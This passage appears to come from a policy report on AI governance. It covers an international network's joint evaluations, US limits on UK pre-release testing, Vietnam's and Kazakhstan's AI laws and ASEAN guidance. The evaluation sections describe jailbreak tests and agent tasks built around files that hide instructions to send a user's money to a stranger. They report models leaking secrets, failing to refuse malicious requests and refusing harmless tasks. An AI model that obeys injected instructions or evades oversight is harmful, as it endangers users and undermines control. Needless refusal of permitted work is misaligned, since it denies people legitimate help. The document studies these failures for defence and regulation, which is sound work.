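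Kenya is the only clear adopting country among them. Singapore also relies on foreign developers for the most advanced models, but it writes its own testing standards. Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Brazil are outside the network, so their officials can read what it publishes but do not help draft it.

The members removed "safety" from the network's name when they met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an outside account, describes a move towards rigorous, comparable evaluation and away from institutional safety frameworks. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes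 that year, so the change may have been partly diplomatic, but the network's work also seems to have changed. In early 2025 the members were testing how well models refuse harmful requests, while the guidance they finished in July 2026 is mostly about measuring what models can do and omits refusal tests.

Britain has coordinated the network since the San Diego meeting, and the UK AI Security Institute took on the job of turning the members' shared lessons into more detailed guidance. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

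### Three joint tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the members ran three joint tests. Each time they mainly wanted to compare methods, not to rank models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two others for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual exam | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking puzzles |
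| Languages | 14 in the multilingual exam | 10, including Kiswahili (Swahili) | 9 for fraud and leaks, including Kiswahili |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan | Singapore for fraud and leaks, UK AISI for hacking |

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how the Singaporean, American and British institutes gave the same model the same questions and got different scores. In mathematics, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. After exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. In reading comprehension, the Americans measured 82.7 and the British 73.3, largely because the Americans had put more work into their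 instructions and had the model reason step by step.

Neither reading score was wrong, so a regulator's pass mark of, say, 80 would mean little unless the rule also specified the method. China's Action Plan proposes mutual recognition of safety assessments, which would face the same problem.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual test with about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated the prompts from English into nine other languages, though they translated only part of the set for some languages. Singapore ran the models, and then both a third AI model and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

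On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, including in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training data. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 percentage points below the best other language.

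The two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 points in a single category. Some answers were partly or wholly in English. In one case, a model declined to reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

Human and AI judges disagreed on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the AI judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. A regulator that relied on software alone would therefore pass some answers that its own staff would reject. China's chatbot standard offers some protection against this because it requires both human and software checks.

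Translation alone was also not enough. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

The method is less dated than the scores, which come from single runs, few annotators and two models that are now old. A regulator should therefore not assume that current models have the same gaps.

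In the July 2025 agent test, the members gave models simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as finding a fake passport, or reading a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore tested two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, on 156 tasks in each of the nine languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

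The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Those figures look worse than they are, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The results for openly malicious requests are easier to interpret, since only a refusal counted as a pass. In Kiswahili the two agents together refused 23% of them. The smaller model refused none of the 29 malicious requests involving sensitive information, and the larger one refused six. Language was not the main problem, since the larger model's overall pass rate in Kiswahili, 51%, was above its average for all nine languages. For a Kenyan buyer, the choice of model would have mattered more than the choice between English and Kiswahili.

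AI judges did worse here than in the language test. They disagreed with Kenya's human annotators in about 40% of the Kiswahili cases.

In the hacking half of the test, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the scores far more than the settings did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per puzzle hardly improved its results, and the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. A small laboratory can therefore save money by keeping the lower text limit and stopping after about five attempts.

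The United States did not take part in either of the 2025 tests, though the hacking teams used CAISI's version of one of the two puzzle sets.

### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, scores the answers. Its advice to evaluators follows the order of the work:

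1. Decide what the test is for and define exactly what it should measure. An evaluator of hiring software, for example, has to know whether the employer cares more about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through.
2. Choose from existing sets of questions, or benchmarks. Read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen them in training.
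3. Fix the procedure. Score every model by the same rules, but allow different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Stay close to real conditions of use.
4. Try out prompts and settings on a few questions, then refine them on 70–80% of the set. Keep the other 20–30% for the final score, and don't look at them beforehand.
5. Write the code in separate, replaceable parts, number each version and document its limits.
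6. Begin with small runs. Keep complete logs, with the model's version, provider and settings, and compare a sample of the AI judge's scores with human ones.
7. Look for faults. The model may have found the answers online or noticed that it was in a test, and the company hosting it may have been running a degraded version. Report how uncertain the results are.

The network's guidance leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. It doesn't cover how to write new tests, how to interpret the results, or how to test agents and safeguards against misuse, though the members had already jointly tried testing both agents and safeguards. They may cover some of these topics in later documents, and agents are next.

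The network's guidance is strong on measurement, but it also sets no pass mark, leaving the threshold to whoever uses it. TC260's chatbot standard has several pass marks but gives little guidance on how to get the best performance out of a model or how uncertain a result is. A ministry could sensibly take its thresholds from the Chinese standard and its testing procedure from the network. Borrowing from the network would be hard to detect, though, because keeping logs and setting aside test questions are ordinary good practice in computer science.

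### What a government outside the network can use

Almost all of this is free. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open-source testing programs that come with many benchmarks installed. The prompts from the language test are in Moonshot's public repository. UK AISI also released an Engineering Playbook in 2026 and developed the statistical tool that the hacking teams used to separate the effects of different settings. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the guidance as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, which don't have to be in member countries.

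Some members have also published shorter guides. According to AISI, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision that the test will inform, run a light test, and investigate further only if they find a problem. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains what to put in a report so that others can understand and trust the results. It also recommends withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

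Tanzania, where Kiswahili is also a national language, is not a member of the network, but its communications regulator could download the Kiswahili prompts and try them on an open-weight chatbot. At two minutes an answer, one person could judge about 700 answers in 23 hours. Having a second person judge the same answers would expose borderline cases and bring the total to 47 hours. The regulator would also need a programmer for perhaps a week or two and some rented computing power. For a language the network has not covered, correcting machine translations of the prompts, at five minutes each, would add about 58 hours.

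Most governments could manage that once. Testing agents takes much more work, because somebody also has to translate the tools. The network translated 132 tools into each language, and mistakes sometimes stopped them from working. Vij and colleagues' report lists 46 contributors, and Seah and colleagues' lists 70. Even Australia relied on researchers from five outside bodies, including a university institute and private security firms, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A country with no institute might do better to pay a local university than to set up an institute.

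Unless a model is open-weight, lack of access limits a regulator's testing more than lack of staff does. A regulator can test a closed commercial model as a paying customer, but only after release and usually with the developer's safeguards switched on. Testing it earlier requires the developer's agreement.

### Money for AI governance abroad

British aid for AI governance predates the network. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the Foreign Office announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, £38 million of it from Britain and the rest from Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners. The programme was to begin in Africa, and its plans included funding at least eight AI laboratories at African universities and helping at least ten countries write sound AI regulation. The help with regulation is closer to rule-making than most of the Chinese courses or anything in the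 American exports programme. But the programme was also meant to support local innovators and work on African languages, so much less than £80 million was for governance.

The network's launch also brought more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. That research may eventually help a regulator draft a labelling rule, but the money won't pay for the regulator's staff.

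Britain's more recent agreements have mostly been with countries that already have institutes. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised to work on compatible security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Other countries could use the standards if the two governments publish them. A staff exchange would probably help a regulator in Hanoi or Nairobi more than one in Ottawa. Britain will have a chance to offer more in 2027, when it chairs the G20, whose members include Brazil and Indonesia. The government has said it will put AI at the centre of its presidency.

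### Washington's hold on British testing

Leading developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release, which few other governments can do. In 2026 it became clear that the developers also need Washington's consent. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

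On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and limited it to American organisations.

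Two days before the story broke, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI.

The request made some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous until people fix them, and each extra tester adds some risk of a leak. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the request alongside the White House's concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

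The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, 17 days after the restriction became public, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Bloomberg calls UK AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Britain is one of Washington's closest allies. If a request from one White House office was enough to interrupt UK AISI's access, a newer institute in a poorer country could hardly count on getting any. A law like the EU AI Act makes access more secure, because the AI Office's powers don't depend on developers' goodwill. But developers don't want to lose the EU market, and few adopting countries have that kind of leverage.

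Most adopting countries lost little directly, because they had not been receiving unreleased models. They could still lose early warnings if UK AISI finds a dangerous weakness only after their ministries have started using a model. The network's joint tests are less at risk, because every model the network has named in those tests is open-weight.

### Models and applications

A regulator in Malaysia or Kenya will mostly deal with loan apps, exam software and chatbots on government websites, and might reasonably doubt that a network that measures advanced models is useful to it. The network's members partly accept this concern. In February 2026 UK AISI reported that they agreed evaluators should test whole systems as well as the models inside them, but had not settled on how to do it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes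 that much research has studied models, whereas people use AI through applications. Its guide covers choosing the relevant risks, building realistic test conditions and combining human and automated scoring.

For example, a loan app's model may resist every jailbreak while the app gives it out-of-date income records and turns down people who could repay. No benchmark of the model would reveal that. The app's regulator would have to run realistic applications through the whole system and compare the decisions with those of a competent loan officer.

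Still, the objection is too strong. Gemma 2, one of the models in the language test, is a small open model, the kind a local company might well build on. Half of the agent test covered fraud and leaked customer data, which are everyday risks for a bank.

The network provides testing methods, but these can't determine which uses of AI to ban, who is liable for a wrong decision or whether a lender must explain a refusal. A central bank might take its rules on these matters from the EU AI Act and still require lenders to test their chatbots by the network's method. A comparison of its rules with the European law would then show only what it borrowed from the EU.

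## Vietnam and Kazakhstan: binding AI laws

Vietnam and Kazakhstan both passed general AI laws in late 2025 and signed the founding agreement of WAICO, a Chinese-led organization, in July 2026. Their laws mostly resemble European rules rather than Chinese ones, and parts of Kazakhstan's law and Vietnam's drafts follow the EU AI Act almost word for word. Both laws passed before WAICO existed, so they can't show how membership affects a country's rules. But having a European-style law evidently didn't keep either government from joining.

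### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for it. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It replaced the AI chapter of a law on the digital technology industry, which had taken effect two months earlier, on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

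The new law covers Vietnamese and foreign organizations that develop, supply or use AI in Vietnam. It exempts systems used only for defence, security or cryptography, which probably includes much police surveillance. The law sorts systems into three risk classes. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. The rest are low-risk.

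The law prohibits certain acts but has no separate class for banned systems. Nobody may use AI to do something that is already illegal, to exploit children or other vulnerable groups, or to deceive people systematically with simulated persons or events. The law also bans creating or spreading falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order, and disabling the means of human oversight.

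Before a system goes into use, its provider must classify it by risk. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must also prepare a file on the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, the main regulator. High-risk systems then need a conformity assessment. An outside body must assess those on a list issued by the prime minister, while providers may assess other high-risk systems themselves. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam.

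Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images and video in a form that software can read. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must add a label that people can recognise, with looser rules for films and art.

Violators face administrative or criminal penalties, and the law leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government. Unlike the EU AI Act, the law also has a rule on compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organization using it must compensate the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. A Vietnamese hospital might struggle to recover the money from a supplier in California or Shenzhen, especially if it has signed a contract that excludes reimbursement.

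### The decree and the high-risk list

On 30 April 2026 the government adopted Decree 142, which fills in much of the detail and took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI*. *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, explains that office-support tools, internal systems and AI for games may fall outside the high- and medium-risk classes. When a provider notifies the ministry, the ministry's portal automatically issues an identification code, so the code is not evidence that an official has examined the system.

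Providers and deployers (organizations that use AI in their work) have 72 hours to report an urgent serious incident and five working days to report other serious incidents. A follow-up report is due within 15 days.

Providers were legally required to notify the ministry, but on 5 June, three months after the law took effect, the portal for doing so had still not opened, and Tilleke & Gibbins knew of no formal alternative.

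The list of high-risk systems came in July. Báo Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), on the government's news site, gives six areas:

- education, such as automatic grading and monitoring of students' behaviour
- ethnic and religious affairs, such as automatic decisions on registrations
- health care, where the examples are surgical robots and other surgical support
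- banking, including automatic decisions on credit
- court proceedings, for wide-area biometric identification in public-interest civil cases
- transport, with 31 systems

Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems on the list and says it takes effect on 15 August 2026. Two thirds of these systems are in transport. Vietnam took the idea of a list from Europe but chose its own contents. The list omits employment, policing and migration, which are all high-risk areas under the EU AI Act, and includes a section on ethnic and religious affairs that has no counterpart in the Act.

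Systems already in use before the law have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

### Kazakhstan's law

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025). The website ismet.kz gives 16 January, probably because it counted the 60-day waiting period from the signature, whereas the official text counts from publication. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

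Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a shorter law with few procedures, according to an unofficial translation on the state's legal database. It covers the creation and operation of AI systems generally and has no broad exemption for defence. The duties fall mostly on a system's "owners and holders".

Kazakhstan also has three risk classes, but they depend on what would happen if the AI system broke down or stopped. The failure of a minimal-risk system would barely affect users. The failure of a medium-risk system could make their work less effective or cause them moral or material harm, and the failure of a high-risk system could cause an emergency or seriously damage the economy, infrastructure or people's lives. This test makes sense for a power grid but works badly for a hiring system that rejects qualified women while running without interruption.

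A second scale ranks systems by autonomy. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. In a medium-autonomy system, the software decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision. In a high-autonomy system, the software decides and nobody can correct or cancel the decision.

The law bans seven capabilities, including subconscious manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and detecting emotions without consent. Other laws may make exceptions for social scoring and emotion detection.

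Owners classify their own systems, keep documents and manage risks, updating their assessment at least once a year. They don't have to notify a regulator or obtain a conformity assessment before launch. An owner who wants a high-risk system on an official list of "trusted" systems must have it audited.

Users must be told when AI has produced a good or service. Realistic synthetic content must carry both a machine-readable mark and a visible or otherwise perceptible warning. Owners and holders of an AI system are responsible for ensuring that its output complies with Kazakh law.

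Zhaslan Madiyev, who signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, heads the ministry in charge. The law leaves several things to ministry orders, including the list of documents that owners must keep. According to a blog post on Astana Hub, written soon after the law took effect, the ministry had not yet issued that list.

Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes a new two-part article in the code of administrative offences. One part punishes owners or users who mislead people by not disclosing AI-generated content, and the other punishes harm caused by AI. A company that labels its output but neglects risk management therefore seems to face no penalty under this article unless its AI causes harm.

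Kazakhstan's fines are small. Astana Hub puts them at about 433,000 tenge for a large company and 865,000 for a repeat offence within a year, both less than $2,000. The EU AI Act's maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suspension would hurt a company far more than the fine, and ismet.kz reports that repeat offenders can in some cases lose the right to operate the system.

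### The same loan software in both countries

Suppose that a bank in each country imports software that approves or refuses small loans without a human decision.

In Vietnam, the software is on the high-risk list. The provider must file its classification with the ministry, complete a conformity assessment and keep logs. The bank must monitor the software and make sure staff can intervene. If the software was already running in February 2026, the provider and the bank have until September 2027 to comply.

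In Kazakhstan, the bank could reasonably classify the software as medium-risk, because loan officers could take over if it stopped working. The bank has to manage the risks and tell customers how the automated processing works and how to object. It does not have to notify any official before using the software with customers.

Read literally, Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring covers any assessment of people over time based on their known or predicted personal characteristics, which roughly describes a bank's credit model. Under the EU AI Act, such a score is illegal only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context. Kazakhstan left out those conditions and instead allowed exceptions in other laws, and banking or credit-bureau law presumably contains one.

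### Beside the European and Chinese rules

China's rules in this table are the 2023 measures on generative AI and the later labelling rules.

| Feature | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI except purely defence, security and cipher uses | All AI | All AI except military, national security and pure research uses | Generative AI services for the public | EU for both |
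| Risk classes | Three, by possible harm or deception | Three, by effect of a breakdown; three levels of autonomy | Four, mainly by use | None; extra duties for services that can shape opinion | Vietnam: EU. Kazakhstan: neither |
| Banned uses | Exploitation, harmful deception, dangerous falsified content | Seven capabilities, including social scoring | Nine practices, including social scoring | Mostly banned content | Kazakhstan: EU. Vietnam: partly EU |
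| Before launch | Notice to ministry; conformity assessment if high-risk | Owner's own classification and risk management | Conformity assessment if high-risk | Security assessment and filing for services that can shape opinion | Vietnam: EU. Kazakhstan: neither |
| Labelling | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes | Both kinds on realistic synthetic content | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes | Visible and hidden labels | Both sources |
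| Content | No falsified content that seriously threatens security or order | Output must obey national law; owner responsible | No general rule on legal or political content | Provider responsible; "socialist core values" | Both partly China |
| Most capable models | No special duties | No special duties | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | No special duties | Neither |
| Main regulator | Science ministry | AI ministry | AI Office and national authorities | Internet regulator, with other departments | Neither |
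| Penalties | Details left to the government | Small fines, possible suspension | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Mostly under other laws | Neither |

The labelling row does not help trace influence, and the content row needs careful reading because both laws refer to other legislation. Vietnam bans the use of AI for anything illegal, and its criminal law already punishes propaganda against the state, so the state can censor chatbots without a list like TC260's 31 content risks.

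### Copying or coincidence

Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring probably draws on the EU AI Act. Both bans apply to scoring "over a certain period of time", a phrase that a drafter working independently would have had no particular reason to add. Kazakhstan's first three bans, on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring, also follow the European order.

The Kazakh article on risk management is another near-translation of the EU's. Both describe a continuous process over a system's whole life that covers intended use and foreseeable misuse and leads to "appropriate and targeted" measures. Kazakhstan's rule is stricter on paper because it applies to all AI systems, while the EU's applies only to high-risk ones. But Kazakhstan left out most of the checks that would show whether anyone complies.

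Vietnam's drafts are better evidence than its final law. Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a National Assembly draft of 6 October, had four risk levels and a full set of duties for general-purpose models. Like the EU, it defined systemic risk as a risk specific to those models' "high-impact capabilities" that can spread at scale along the value chain. A model could be classed as posing systemic risk if its training used more computing than a threshold set by the government. Its provider could then argue that it posed no such risk, an unusual procedure that is also in the EU AI Act.

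The National Assembly's draft of 10 October kept most of this, along with bans on social scoring and on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images. The final law, two months later, dropped all of these provisions and mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help build. Neither the drafts nor the law gives a reason for the cut. Perhaps officials doubted that Vietnam could make American or Chinese developers comply.

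Both drafts also banned AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state. The ban sounds like the Chinese rules, but Vietnam had its own reasons for it, and the drafts contain none of the sample sizes or pass rates that TC260 sets.

Official statements are consistent with the legal texts. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, published on VietnamPlus by the state news agency, reports that the safeguards for high-risk systems draw on EU and South Korean models, and compares the support for industry to Japan's. The passage doesn't mention China, and Vietnam would have had little reason to hide Chinese influence from a domestic audience.

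Law firms agree that Vietnam's AI law draws on the EU AI Act but disagree about how much. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the concepts as lifted from the EU Act, while Baker McKenzie (2026) sees similar terms but many discrepancies. Baker McKenzie's description fits the final law better, though Rajah & Tann's would have fit the drafts. Similar wording does not prove that Vietnam copied the EU. Vietnam's definition of an AI system closely resembles the EU's, but the EU's closely resembles the OECD's, so Vietnam could have taken it from either.

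There is less evidence for Kazakhstan. Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence* mentions "global practices" in connection with the national AI platform, but the phrase is too vague to point to any particular country. Kazakh officials attended a Chinese workshop in Shanghai in October 2025, but Tokayev signed the law only a month later. Before he signed it, the Senate had sent the bill back to the lower house with amendments, according to Turetskiy's (2025) *About the Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*. There was little time for anything learned in Shanghai to influence the text.

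### Whether the suppliers show in the law

Both countries use American and Chinese technology. In 2024 the Vietnamese technology company FPT announced a $200 million data centre project with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had won contracts for 5G equipment in Vietnam. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer, opened in 2025, runs on Nvidia chips, and researchers at Nazarbayev University built the Kazakh language model KazLLM on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Huawei equipment is common in Kazakh telecoms networks.

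None of this is obvious from the laws. Both governments seem more concerned with reducing their dependence on foreigners in general. In Vietnam, important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure if the prime minister puts them on a list. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* also notes the law's emphasis on digital sovereignty. The government plans a national AI development fund, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that qualifying Vietnamese generative AI systems get legal protection during testing.

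Kazakhstan requires "local" systems, which have no connection to public networks, for legally restricted data. A ministry with such data can't use a chatbot hosted in the United States or China. But it could download an open-weight model from either country and run it on its own machines, because the rule doesn't limit whose model it uses.

One Vietnamese provision benefits foreign suppliers by letting providers account for their systems to officials without disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. This exemption may owe more to trade law than to any AI law. Vietnam belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that restricts members from demanding source code as a condition of sale. The exemption protects Chinese developers as much as American ones, and makes it harder for Vietnam's regulator to learn about the foreign systems it has allowed into the country.

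### Frontier risks

Neither law requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to prepare for a loss of control. Vietnam came close with its October drafts, which would have required developers of models with systemic risk to test their models for weaknesses by attacking them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The 10 October version would also have let officials ban a model from the Vietnamese market if it broke these rules.

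Decree 142 widens the gap. According to index.vn, providers classify AI systems, and they classify a model only when it is a component of a particular system. If a developer released an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities, the classification rules would apply only when somebody built a system with it.

Vietnamese officials have some powers that could help in an emergency. They can order the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident, which includes an event that only risks significant harm. VietnamPlus reported that the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, also stressed that people must keep ultimate responsibility for critical social matters. But this principle is about who makes decisions in a hospital or a court, and a developer could follow it without checking whether a model evades control.

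Kazakhstan's high-autonomy class covers a worrying kind of AI system, one whose decisions no person can correct or cancel. The law doesn't ban these systems but leaves the rules for them to other laws, so the class has little effect by itself. Another article requires all systems to exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences, which no developer can guarantee.

The principle on loss of control in TC260's Framework 2.0 predates both laws. The drafters may have read it, but neither law makes it a duty.

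### Levels of adoption

| Foreign model | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Make binding: duties by risk class, conformity assessment | Make binding: several bans, risk management |
| Chinese institutions and training | Take part: signed the WAICO agreement | Take part: signed the WAICO agreement, attended a workshop |
| China's AI rules and TC260 standards | No clear adoption | No clear adoption |
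| American rules and standards | No clear adoption | No clear adoption |
| Allied network's testing methods | No clear adoption; not a member | No clear adoption; not a member |

Calling Kazakhstan's rules "binding" slightly overstates their force, because the provisions closest to European rules have the weakest checks behind them. The legal guide publisher Chambers has also published a warning that inconsistencies between the AI law, the personal data law and the new Digital Code could make enforcement harder. Vietnam is unlikely to enforce the borrowed rules on most older systems before March 2027.

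Vietnam could still move closer to China or the EU without changing its law. The law encourages recognising foreign conformity assessments, and Decree 142 already accepts equivalent international technical documentation. The draft of 10 October would have recognised a foreign assessment only if it gave at least as much protection as Vietnamese law. The final law omits that condition, so officials have more freedom to decide whether to accept Chinese or European test reports.

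## Singapore, Malaysia and ASEAN: voluntary guidance and testing standards

While Vietnam was moving towards a binding law, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which it belongs, issued two voluntary guides. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) led the work on the first and chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. Singapore also gives away testing tools and is trying to make its testing methods an international standard. It supplies safety rules to its neighbours, as do China, the United States and the EU.

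### The 2024 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Months earlier, Reuters' *Exclusive-Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) had reported that Meta, IBM and Google were among the technology companies that received a confidential draft for comment. Reuters called the business-friendly draft a setback for EU officials, who had toured Asia that year to promote their own approach.

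ASEAN (2024) wrote the guide mainly for organizations that build or use "traditional" AI, the kind that predicts or classifies. It recommends that they set up internal oversight, decide how closely people should supervise each system, manage data and models throughout their life, and keep staff and customers informed.

Suppose a private hospital in Penang buys software that predicts cardiac arrest. Under the guide, the hospital would first assess what harm a wrong prediction could do. Because a patient could die, a doctor should probably be "in the loop", making every decision with the software's advice. (For less dangerous uses, a person may be "over the loop", supervising and stepping in when necessary, or "out of the loop", not involved in the decisions.) The hospital's contract would require the developer to provide information about the training data and safeguards. The hospital would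 tell doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, had most affected a prediction. If the model is too opaque for that, the hospital could at least record whether the same patient data always produces the same result. After installation, it would watch for falling accuracy and let patients ask for a review.

A hospital that did none of this would break no rule, unless national law happened to require the same thing.

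The ASEAN guide's four components come from Singapore. Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance* notes that Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework has the same four. Three of the guide's six case studies are also set in Singapore. But ASEAN lists other sources, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. One of the guide's seven principles, "Privacy and Data Governance", has the same name as a requirement in the EU guidelines. So the EU had some influence on the guide through its older voluntary guidance.

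The approach may also have spread to Brunei, which has its own guide. Trajano (2025), in a survey of the region, describes that guide as similar to ASEAN's.

### The supplement on generative AI

In January 2025 the ministers launched a supplement on generative AI, which is also voluntary (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*). Its audience is narrower, because ASEAN (2025) addresses the recommendations to regional policymakers and explicitly leaves out advice to national governments. Companies get some general guidance in the opening chapters, but the recommendations list measures for ASEAN "to explore", such as a common definition of an AI incident, benchmarks in the region's languages and a list of preferred testing tools.

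A page on frontier risks covers AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN treated these as future risks because, it said, experts broadly agreed that current technology could not escape human control. Models have improved greatly in the almost two years since. In response to these risks, ASEAN mainly proposed sharing safety research and working with the region's AI safety institutes, which would not require anyone to test a model.

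The supplement's nine policy areas are close to those in Singapore's own framework for generative AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Both sets have the same headings in the same order, so it is very unlikely that they were drafted independently.

An appendix to ASEAN's guidance lists 32 documents that the drafters consulted. Five are Singaporean, five come from the US government, three come from American technology companies and three are Chinese. One of the Chinese documents is version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which was then four months old. This is a citation of a TC260 document in guidance outside China, but a weak one, because the appendix doesn't connect any of the 32 documents to a particular recommendation. In the chapters on data, development and security, by contrast, ASEAN names ISO, NIST and the OECD as bodies whose work it should follow, and it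 recommends a NIST document as a reference on types of attack.

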